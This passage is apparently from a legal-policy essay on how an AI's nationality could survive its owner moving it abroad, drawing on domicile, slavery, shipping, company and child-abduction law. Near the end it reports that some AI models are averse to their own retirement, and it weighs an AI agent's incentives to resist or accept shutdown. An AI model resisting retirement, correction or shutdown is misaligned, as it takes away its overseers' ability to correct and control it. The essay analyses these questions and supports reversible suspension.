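The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule in *Lord Advocate v. Jaffrey*, decided in 1920 and reported in 1921. According to a summary under the case's Scottish name, *Mackinnon's Trustees v Inland Revenue*, a Scotsman signed a deed of separation in 1893 and left for Australia with his wife's approval. He lived in Brisbane from 1899 until he died in 1918, and bigamously married another woman there. His wife stayed in Scotland until her death in 1915, but the judges held that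 she died domiciled in Australia.

She had agreed to his leaving, but that is different from agreeing to have her legal home in Australia. Lord Dunedin treated it as settled law that a wife's domicile "follows any change which he makes", even if the couple live apart. In 1926 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for much of the Empire, held that even a formal judicial separation did not give a wife a domicile of her own.

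*Jaffrey* was a tax case about a woman who had died, but the rule also harmed living wives. A wife could generally seek a divorce only in the courts of her husband's domicile, so if he deserted her in Edinburgh and settled in Brisbane, she might have to sue him there. Lord Cave, however, recognised authority for an exception where a husband had wronged his wife and then changed his domicile to deprive her of a remedy, because the courts would not let him rely on his own wrong.

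The Scottish Law Commission, which advises on law reform, traced the rule that a wife takes her husband's domicile to the old idea that husband and wife were one legal person. Defenders of the rule usually argued that most wives live with their husbands and want to. In the early 1970s the Commission observed that this defence arguably fails when a wife insists on living apart. Parliament ended the rule throughout the United Kingdom in the *Domicile and Matrimonial Proceedings Act 1973*, which took full effect on 1 January 1974, 25 years after British wives gained an independent nationality. Ireland ended it in the *Domicile and Recognition of Foreign Divorces Act 1986*.

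The old domicile rule resembles a hosting rule because a private decision to move was enough to change domicile, and no government had to accept anyone as a national. But the husband in *Jaffrey* moved while his wife stayed, whereas a company that moves an AI abroad usually stays where it is. A law that placed an AI's legal home at its owner's head office would be a closer match. If the owner moved that office from Montreal to Dublin, an AI still running in Montreal would have its legal home in Ireland.

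Losing a domicile was also less dangerous than losing a nationality. A person who abandoned a chosen domicile without acquiring another got back the one she had at birth, so nobody could end up without one. The wife in *Jaffrey* kept her right to live in Scotland because her nationality had not changed. The marriage and parentage cases do not separate domicile and nationality so clearly. A country could let an AI's move change which law governs its contracts without changing its nationality.

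### Enslaved people whose owners took them across a border

In the slavery cases, an owner travelled for his own purposes and took a person whom the law at home treated as property. The courts then had to decide whether the journey had changed that person's status. The wrong was slavery itself, and the people who suffered it were human beings whether or not a court recognised their rights, so only the legal mechanism is relevant to AI.

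Charles Stewart brought James Somerset, a slave, from the American colonies to England. Somerset left Stewart's service and refused to go back, so Stewart had him seized and held on a ship in the Thames, intending to send him to Jamaica for sale. Somerset's godparents applied for a writ of habeas corpus, which requires whoever is holding a person to justify the detention. In *Somerset v. Stewart* (1772), one of his lawyers argued before the Court of King's Bench that even if English law recognised him as a servant, it could not oblige him "to remove, at the will of the master" to a country with harsh laws or none.

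Lord Mansfield, the presiding judge, had urged the parties to settle. He worried about the effect of freeing 14,000 or 15,000 people at once, and put their owners' possible loss at more than £700,000. But when the parties insisted on a decision, he ordered Somerset's release. He held that a master could exercise such power only if the law of the country where he used it allowed it. He also held that slavery was so odious that only positive law, meaning law a state has established, could support it. English law did not allow Stewart to hold Somerset in order to send him abroad for sale.

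The decision left open what would happen to someone who went back. Grace James, an enslaved woman, came to England from Antigua with a Mrs Allan in 1822 and returned with her the next year. Rosemary Auchmuty writes in *The Slave, Grace (1827)* that James lived as a free woman in Antigua until she offended Mrs Allan over something trifling. She was then publicly flogged and learned that the Allans still considered her a slave. In 1825 customs officers took her into their charge on the ground that she had been imported illegally. Ganz (2025) writes in *Liberty in "Parenthesis"* that James had given herself up to them as contraband to obtain her freedom.

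Lord Stowell, a judge of the High Court of Admiralty in London, ruled against James in 1827. He accepted that she had been free in England, but held that England could not alter the law of Antigua, which had made her a slave again when she returned. Stowell had retired by the time the court considered a remedy. His successor, who had argued James's side as a lawyer, refused to hand her over and awarded the Allans damages instead. James was therefore free in practice, but Stowell's ruling stood. Ganz describes how it in effect exiled Mary Prince, another enslaved woman who had come to London, because she was free only as long as she stayed there.

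In *Commonwealth v. Aves* (1836), a New Orleans couple named Slater had brought a girl named Med to Massachusetts and claimed the right to take her back to Louisiana as a slave. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw held that an owner who voluntarily brought a slave into the state could not take her out again without her consent. He said that people in Med's position became free "not so much because any alteration is made in their status" as because no Massachusetts law allowed anyone to detain or remove them by force.

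Med was too young to consent, and her mother could not decide for her because the mother was herself a slave. Shaw therefore placed the girl in custody until a judge could consider appointing a guardian. The British nationality Acts, by contrast, did not require anyone to speak for a child whose father naturalised.

Shaw also distinguished slavery from marriage and parenthood. Every country recognises husbands, wives, parents and children, even if the details of the law vary, so those relationships continue when a family travels. Slavery existed only where local law created it, so a master's rights ended at the border. Shaw did not decide some cases, including that of an owner who was only passing through. The US Constitution required free states to return slaves who had escaped from other states, but Med had not escaped.

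Missouri, a slave state, once went further than Shaw. According to the Missouri State Archives' *Missouri's Dred Scott Case, 1846-1857*, the state's courts had held since 1824 that an owner who took a slave to live in free territory freed him permanently, even if they later came back. Dred Scott sued for his freedom in 1846, after his owner, the army surgeon John Emerson, had taken him to live for years at army posts in Illinois and at Fort Snelling, in free territory. The rule required the owner's consent to the stay, but not the slave's, so the lawyers for Emerson's widow argued that Emerson had gone only because the army ordered him to.

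A jury found for Scott in 1850. Two years later, the Missouri Supreme Court abandoned the rule by two votes to one, commenting that "Times now are not as they were". The majority thought Missouri did not have to enforce other places' antislavery laws against its own policy. The decision changed the legal effect of Scott's earlier moves, although he had not moved again since he sued.

In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Black Americans descended from slaves could not be citizens, so Scott could not sue in federal court. It also held that Congress had no power to ban slavery at Fort Snelling, and that Scott's time in Illinois did not make him free because his status depended on Missouri law. A new owner freed Scott and his family less than three months later. DocsTeach's *Dred Scott v. Sandford* explains that the Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments overturned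 the decision after the Civil War. Ethel Mackenzie's lawyer later relied on the Fourteenth Amendment.

These cases match an owned AI better than marriage does in several ways. The owner chose the destination and usually travelled for his own benefit. The journey could turn property into a person or a person into property, as might happen to an AI that moved between Utah and a country that recognised AI persons. Unlike the marriage cases, they also show that a move can benefit the one who is moved. An owner might take an AI abroad for cheaper electricity, and the AI might gain a legal status there because the country's laws were more generous. If the owner later brought it home, a court would have to choose between Lord Stowell's approach and Missouri's original one.

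Shaw's distinction suggests that an AI might lose its status when its owner moves it abroad. If A's statute were the only reason the AI counted as a person, B could treat that status as a local rule that ended at the border. This reasoning kept an oppressive law out of Massachusetts, but it could remove an AI's protection.

Enslaved people and owned AIs also differ in practical ways. Somerset could walk out of Stewart's house, whereas most AIs cannot leave their owner's computers without someone's help. The ship holding Somerset stayed in the Thames long enough for his godparents to reach a judge, but engineers could copy an AI abroad and delete the original in an afternoon. In Missouri, a judge who allowed a freedom suit also ordered that nobody take the petitioner out of the court's jurisdiction, but such an order works only if someone knows to ask for it in time.

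The slavery cases also raise the question of whether an owner may send a person abroad at all. Somerset's lawyers objected to the removal itself, whereas reformers in the marriage cases accepted that a husband could emigrate and objected only to the effect on his wife's nationality. If A recognised an AI as a natural person, A's courts might have to decide whether anyone could own the AI or send it abroad against its will before they considered how the move affected its nationality.

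### Ships

A ship has a nationality although it is an object, so a state could give an AI this kind of nationality without deciding whether the AI was a person. A ship's nationality determines which state must inspect the ship, regulate conditions on board and take responsibility for it internationally, but it gives the ship no rights of its own.

A ship gets its nationality by being registered. The owner applies to a country's registry with proof of ownership and the ship's measurements, and pays a fee. If the ship is already on another country's register, the new registry normally requires evidence that the old one has removed it. Once registered, the ship can fly the country's flag. It keeps that nationality wherever it sails, so a Norwegian ship is still Norwegian in Singapore.

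Article 91 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, which it does not define. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held, in a case about the oil tanker *Saiga*, that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties and that other states cannot use it to challenge the validity of a registration. A 1986 treaty negotiated under UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, would have required a flag state to involve its own nationals in owning or crewing its ships, but too few states joined for it to come into force.

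Owners therefore have a wide choice of flags. Panama and Liberia run open registries, which accept ships from foreign owners, so a Greek company can register a ship in Liberia that never goes there. Critics call the flags of these registries flags of convenience, because owners may choose them for lower taxes or lighter regulation. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* (2025) reports that the old fear that open registries could not control distant foreign-owned ships has largely subsided. It describes flag states that are unwilling to control their ships as the greater concern, and argues that other states may refuse to recognise those flags.

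Article 92 slightly limits the choice of flag. A ship must sail under only one flag, and if it switches between two for convenience, other states may treat it as having no nationality. Its owner cannot change the flag during a voyage or in a port of call unless the ship has really changed owners or registries. This prevents a captain from raising a different flag when a patrol boat appears, but an owner who completes the paperwork can still change the ship's nationality for purely commercial reasons.

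Today's AIs are property, so ships are a better model for them than wives or children. A register would avoid the main defect of a hosting rule, because an AI on A's register would remain A's wherever it ran. B could still regulate the AI while it ran in B. ITLOS's *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* (2026) notes that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives states powers and duties over foreign ships as well as their own.

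Ship registration is a less suitable model for an AI with interests of its own. Changing a ship's flag may harm its crew, or people on a coast where it spills oil, but it cannot harm the ship. An AI that could suffer would need protection from its owner, but registration gives the owner control. Ships are also easier to count than AIs. A registry can attach one entry to one hull, whereas an owner could register one copy of an AI and run thousands of others.

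A ship's nationality does not depend on where the ship is, but it is still insecure. The ship can lose it just because its owner prefers another country's fees.

### Companies

If the law treated an AI as a fictional person, the closest existing model would be a company. Countries use two main connecting factors to tie a company to a state: where its founders registered it (the incorporation theory) and where its managers actually run it (the real seat theory).

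Under the real seat theory, a company could cease to exist legally if its managers moved its headquarters abroad. The old state might no longer accept it as one of its companies, and the new state might not recognise it because it wasn't formed under that state's law. German courts traditionally treated a decision to move a company's seat abroad as a decision to dissolve it. The owners could form a new company in the other country, but they might have to pay tax as if they had sold everything, and make new contracts.

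The EU's highest court first considered the problem in *Daily Mail* (1988). The newspaper's parent company wanted to move its central management to the Netherlands, partly to sell assets without paying British capital gains tax. British law would have let the company survive the move but required the Treasury's consent. The company argued that European law gave it a right to establish itself in another member state. The court ruled against it, reasoning that companies are "creatures of national law" and that each state may decide what keeps its own companies in existence.

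In *Cartesio* (2008), a Hungarian partnership wanted to move its seat to Italy and remain Hungarian. The court held that Hungary could refuse. But it added that a state generally could not force a company into liquidation if it wanted to become a company of another member state whose law allowed this.

The court applied that principle in *Polbud* (2017). A Polish company had moved its registered office to Luxembourg to become a Luxembourg company. The Polish authorities would not remove it from their register until it went through liquidation, the process for winding up a company that is closing. The court held that Poland could protect creditors, employees and minority shareholders, but that requiring liquidation in every case went too far. The ruling applied even if the company carried on its actual business elsewhere. A 2019 EU directive created a common procedure in which officials in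 the old state check the conversion before the company leaves, and the company keeps its legal personality throughout.

A hosting rule has the same weakness as the real seat theory, because both make legal status depend on a fact that somebody can change. A company could lose its legal personality this way, which is a greater loss than Mackenzie's, since she became a foreigner but remained a person. An AI could also lose its legal personality if its owner moved it to a country that did not recognise AI persons.

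But the owners in *Cartesio* were trying to preserve their company's status against the state, while an AI's owner might want its status to lapse. A company also has no wishes apart from those of the people who run and own it, so when its shareholders vote to move it, it makes little sense to ask whether the company agreed. It would be reasonable to ask that about an AI that could form its own preferences.

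*Polbud* shows how a legal person can change nationality without a gap, as children but not wives could under the 1870 Act. Neither the ruling nor the Act protects the original nationality, though. A company that converts successfully becomes a Luxembourg company and stops being a Polish one, so a similar rule would not help an AI stay a national of A.

### Child abduction

A parent who expects to lose a custody dispute may take the child to a country whose courts seem more sympathetic. The 1980 Hague Convention on the Civil Aspects of International Child Abduction, which has more than a hundred member states, is meant to make this pointless. It covers children under 16 who were habitually resident in one member state before someone took them to another, or kept them there, in breach of another person's custody rights.

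The parent who stayed behind can ask for the child's return. If the request reaches a court within a year of the move, the court must normally order the return at once. After a year it must still do so unless the child has settled in the new country. The court can refuse if the parent who stayed behind agreed to the move, if return would expose the child to a grave risk of harm, or if a sufficiently mature child objects. It may not decide who should have custody until it has decided whether to send the child back. A return order doesn't settle custody either, and the courts of the child's home country can usually decide it.

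Like the abducting parent, an owner who moved an AI from A to B because B allowed permanent deletion would be using control over another's location to choose a more favourable law. The rules on wives and children gave effect to a man's naturalisation whatever his reasons. The convention does not change the child's nationality but is meant to deny the parent the advantage, much as Lord Cave would have denied it to a husband who changed his domicile to defeat his wife's claim.

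But an abduction is wrongful only if it breaches someone else's rights. A parent who has sole custody and is under no court order or other legal restriction can usually take a child abroad lawfully. An AI's owner is in that position today, because nobody else has a right to decide where the AI runs. Med's case was different only because a court was willing to take custody of her. The convention would not have helped Don Chapman either, since nobody had abducted him and his father moved the whole family to the United States.

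Returning an AI would also differ from returning a child, because a company could send a copy back to A and keep using the one in B. A court would have to decide whether to order the company to delete the copy in B, which might by then have months of memories that the returned copy lacked.

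## What rules could stop an owner's move from costing an AI its nationality?

Suppose again that a company in country A plans to move its AI to country B, and that A ties the AI's nationality to where it runs. This time the AI has repeatedly told the company that it would prefer to keep running in A, because B lets owners delete AIs permanently.

A could protect the AI's nationality with any of five rules, each modelled on one that lawmakers adopted or lawyers proposed for wives or children. The rules would affect only whether the AI was still a national of A after the company moved it, not whether the company could move it.

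| Rule | Historical model | What the owner must do | What A must do | What B must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss through the owner's act | The 1957 convention on married women | Tell A where the AI is running | Keep the AI on its register and let it run in A again | Nothing, though A may complain about how B treats the AI |
| No loss without a replacement nationality | The British rule of 1870 for children | Prove that B has made the AI its national | Check the proof before ending the nationality | Certify whether it has granted its nationality |
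| Time to declare that the AI keeps its nationality | The British rules of 1914 and 1933 for wives | Let the AI contact A's registry | Tell the AI about the deadline and record its declaration | Let the messages through |
| A right to resume the nationality later | The British rule of 1914 for children | Let the AI apply, and not delete it first | Accept the application without discretion to refuse | Let the AI hold two nationalities or give up B's |
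| A hearing with an independent representative | The special guardian proposed for children | Give notice, open its training records and keep the original until the decision | Appoint the representative and decide the case | Give A's representative access if the AI is already in B |

### Keeping the nationality whatever the owner does

Under Irish law, according to De Groot and Vink, a person's loss of Irish citizenship does not by itself affect their children's citizenship. Under a similar statute in A, an AI would keep its nationality if its owner moved it, sold it or became a foreigner. This would hold even if the AI had agreed to the move, so the owner would gain nothing by retraining it to agree.

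The protection would be weaker if B also made the AI its national. Under the Naturalization Act 1870, Britons who had already naturalised abroad could declare that they wished to stay British. But in the text Motley sent to Washington, the Act did not treat them as British while they were in their new country, unless they had stopped being its subjects. If A followed the same rule, it could not object when the owner deleted the AI in B. A's protection would matter mainly if B gave the AI no nationality, or if the owner later moved it to a third country.

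### Requiring a replacement

If A required a replacement nationality before an AI could lose its own, the result would depend on B's law. The AI would remain a national of A if B did not grant it nationality. If B did, the AI would lose A's nationality even if it objected. The rule would therefore do little beyond preventing statelessness. An owner could look for a country that gave any AI its nationality but no accompanying rights. A could respond by recognising a replacement nationality only if it protected the AI from permanent deletion.

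A should also require proof that B has granted the AI its nationality. De Groot and Vink's survey describes a Slovak rule under which a young child could lose citizenship along with a parent based on another country's promise to grant its own. A similar rule would be risky for an AI, because the company could delete the original before B kept its promise.

### Declaring a wish to keep or resume it

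The AI's statements to the company would not count as a declaration. The *British Nationality and Status of Aliens Act 1914* let the Secretary of State regulate the form and registration of declarations, and anyone who knowingly made a false statement risked three months in prison. A similar penalty could deter an owner from filing a false declaration in the AI's name.

An owner who prevented the AI from declaring anything would be harder to deal with. The owner controls the AI's connections to the outside world, and could switch it off until a twelve-month deadline like that of 1933 had passed. A would therefore have to start the twelve months only once its registry had told the AI about the move, and pause the count while the AI was off.

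A right to resume the nationality protects the AI even less, because the AI loses its nationality first and its owner may delete it in B before it can resume it. A would also have to decide when the right began. Under a later version of the 1914 Act, a woman who was British at birth could apply to resume her nationality while still married if her husband's country was at war with Britain, although the Secretary of State could refuse. An AI could similarly have the right to apply while its owner still kept it in B. The Act also limited the fee for a certificate to five shillings for widows and divorced women who had been British before marrying, but an AI might have no money to pay even a small fee.

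### Holding a hearing first

In a hearing before the move, the AI's preference would be evidence, and the company would have to explain why the AI should lose its nationality. It might struggle to do so, because a reason for running the AI in B, such as cheaper electricity, is not a reason to end its nationality in A.

The AI's representative would have to be independent of the owner, who might profit from the AI's loss of nationality. Parents can have a conflict of interest too. De Groot and Vink quote a Council of Europe memorandum saying that respect for a child's "independent personality" could mean restricting the parents' right to speak for the child in nationality matters. The tribunal should appoint the representative, because if the AI could choose, the owner might train it to choose the owner's lawyer.

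Hearings would be slow and expensive, so the most workable rule is probably to let the AI keep its nationality by default. A hearing would be needed only if country A wanted to end that nationality because the AI no longer had any real connection with the country.

### Finding out what an AI wants

The company in this example trained the AI, so the AI's stated preference for A might be a product of that training. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman (2026) calls a similar inference from Claude's statements circular. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document that describes their moral status as uncertain. Suleyman argues that when Claude expresses the same uncertainty, this is only "a predictable outcome of these training choices."

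He is right about statements that a company has trained a model to make, but some preferences seem to arise without anyone intending them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models choices between tasks and made them perform the ones they chose. The models tended to prefer technical jobs over real estate work, and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and the training objectives did not explain many of them. These findings make it harder to dismiss every AI preference as a product of its owner's wishes, though a preference between tasks is much simpler than a preference between countries.

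The wording of a question can also change the answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that framing alone could shift their self-reports, much more so for Anthropic's and Google's models than for OpenAI's. The paper concludes that a claim such as "our AI reports being content" deserves scepticism.

A tribunal should therefore not rely on one interview. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), a study of which attributes models would rather have, compared every attribute with every other, starting a new conversation each time and varying the order of the options. A tribunal could ask about A and B in the same way and compare the answers with ones its registry had recorded before the company planned the move. It could also forbid the company to retrain the AI until the case was over. These steps would expose a preference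 the company had trained in at the last minute, but not one it had trained in from the start.

An AI that stops objecting may not have changed its mind. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) reports data from the research group Anima Labs in which older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic openly trains its models to view retirement more positively, so the difference may instead mean that this training worked. The models' answers alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

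### Anthropic's retirement interviews

At least one developer, Anthropic, already records its models' preferences. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), the company promised to interview each model when retiring it and to document any preferences the model has about how the company develops and uses future models. It keeps the transcripts with the weights, but did not commit to acting on the preferences.

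Anthropic first tried the process on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model was mostly neutral about its retirement, but it asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to particular models. The company then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. The interviewers suggested a blog, and it agreed. Anthropic also kept the model available to paying users, but did not promise to do the same for other models.

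The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promises went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. They remain in force, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page adds that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

These interviews show that recording preferences is practical, but they offer much less protection than a hearing. The company questions its own model and decides whether to act on the answers. It acknowledges that those answers may depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company. The commitments also concern retirement, so they would not require an interview before the company moved a model to another country.

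### Objections from owners and governments

A company that paid for the weights and the computers may object that A is interfering with its property. A hearing would delay its plans, but the other four rules would let it move the AI at once. Even during a hearing, A could require the company to store the original without running it, which would cost much less than keeping it in service. Anthropic describes preserving weights as a "low-cost first step", whereas the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in line with their number. The company also has a weaker claim to choose the AI's nationality than to choose its data centre, because owning computers does not normally give anyone power over another person's legal status.

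These rules would also burden governments. A country might have to keep track of its AI nationals all over the world and let them return. It would not have to pay for their computers, just as it does not have to house every citizen who comes home. But an AI that nobody would pay to run could not use its right to return.

In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel warns that large numbers of AIs that may or may not be persons could sway elections and accumulate wealth, even if the law gave them only partial rights. A could make them nationals without letting them vote, but he points out that AIs that really deserved equality would then be seriously oppressed.

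Owners could avoid A's rules by training and registering their AIs in B from the start. None of the five rules prevents this, because they protect only a nationality that the AI already has. A could bar companies from serving customers in A with AIs from countries that offer less protection, but that would raise prices for its own residents and might provoke retaliation. A treaty would work better, but governments may be slow to agree on one, as they were even for humans with the 1957 convention on married women.

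Some critics think that no AI should have a nationality. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* opposes both legal personhood for AI and the design of systems that would deserve it. Stanger and Schneier (2026) argue in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* that rights belong to human beings, who must answer for the machines they build. They describe how Character.AI asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a fourteen-year-old's suicide. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive its chatbot's words, and that the chatbot was a service not covered by product-liability law. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument.

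If governments follow this advice, the five rules will be unnecessary. A country that has already made AIs its nationals should still heed the warning about liability and provide that an AI's nationality never reduces its owner's responsibility for harm.

### Inspection, correction and shutdown

The British nationality Acts kept a person's status separate from their responsibility for what they had done. Under section 15 of the 1870 Act, a British subject who became an alien was still liable for earlier acts. Section 16 of the 1914 Act put this more broadly, preserving "any obligation, duty or liability" from before the change. A Liverpool merchant who had cheated his customers would still face their claims after becoming an American. Under both Acts, aliens also stood trial in the same way as British subjects.

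A could apply the same principle to AI. If the AI had damaged a hospital's records before the move, the hospital would keep its claim whether or not the AI lost its nationality. The British sections covered only the person whose nationality changed, so A's law would also have to cover the owner's liability.

Keeping the nationality would not prevent A from inspecting or switching off the AI either, since governments search and detain their own nationals. Keeping it could even help A, because states claim some authority over their nationals abroad.

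Suleyman fears that an AI that believed it had rights might be impossible to control. Schwitzgebel, also concerned about safety, thinks even partial legal protections would hamper shutdown, testing and involuntary modification. These concerns are a serious objection to making AIs legal persons, because a person can usually demand a fair procedure before the state interferes with them. But an AI would have to be a legal person before it could be a national, so letting it keep its nationality after a move would add little to the safety problem.

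The procedure need not be slow. The reversible suspension that Alexander and Simon describe would be available even for AIs with rights. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* finds nothing in human rights law against taking an AI offline temporarily to correct it, as long as the process is fair and the AI has representatives in any appeal. In an emergency, officials could suspend the AI before holding a hearing, just as police can arrest someone before a court hears the case.

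The length of a suspension may affect whether an AI cooperates. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Wulf Kaal considers an AI agent that would lose its earned reputation if caught resisting. If others preserve its record and what it needs to resume work, the agent can do better by accepting a temporary pause than by fighting it. The prospect of an indefinite pause weakens that incentive and can reverse it. A should therefore set a date for reviewing each suspension, and the AI should still be A's national on that date.
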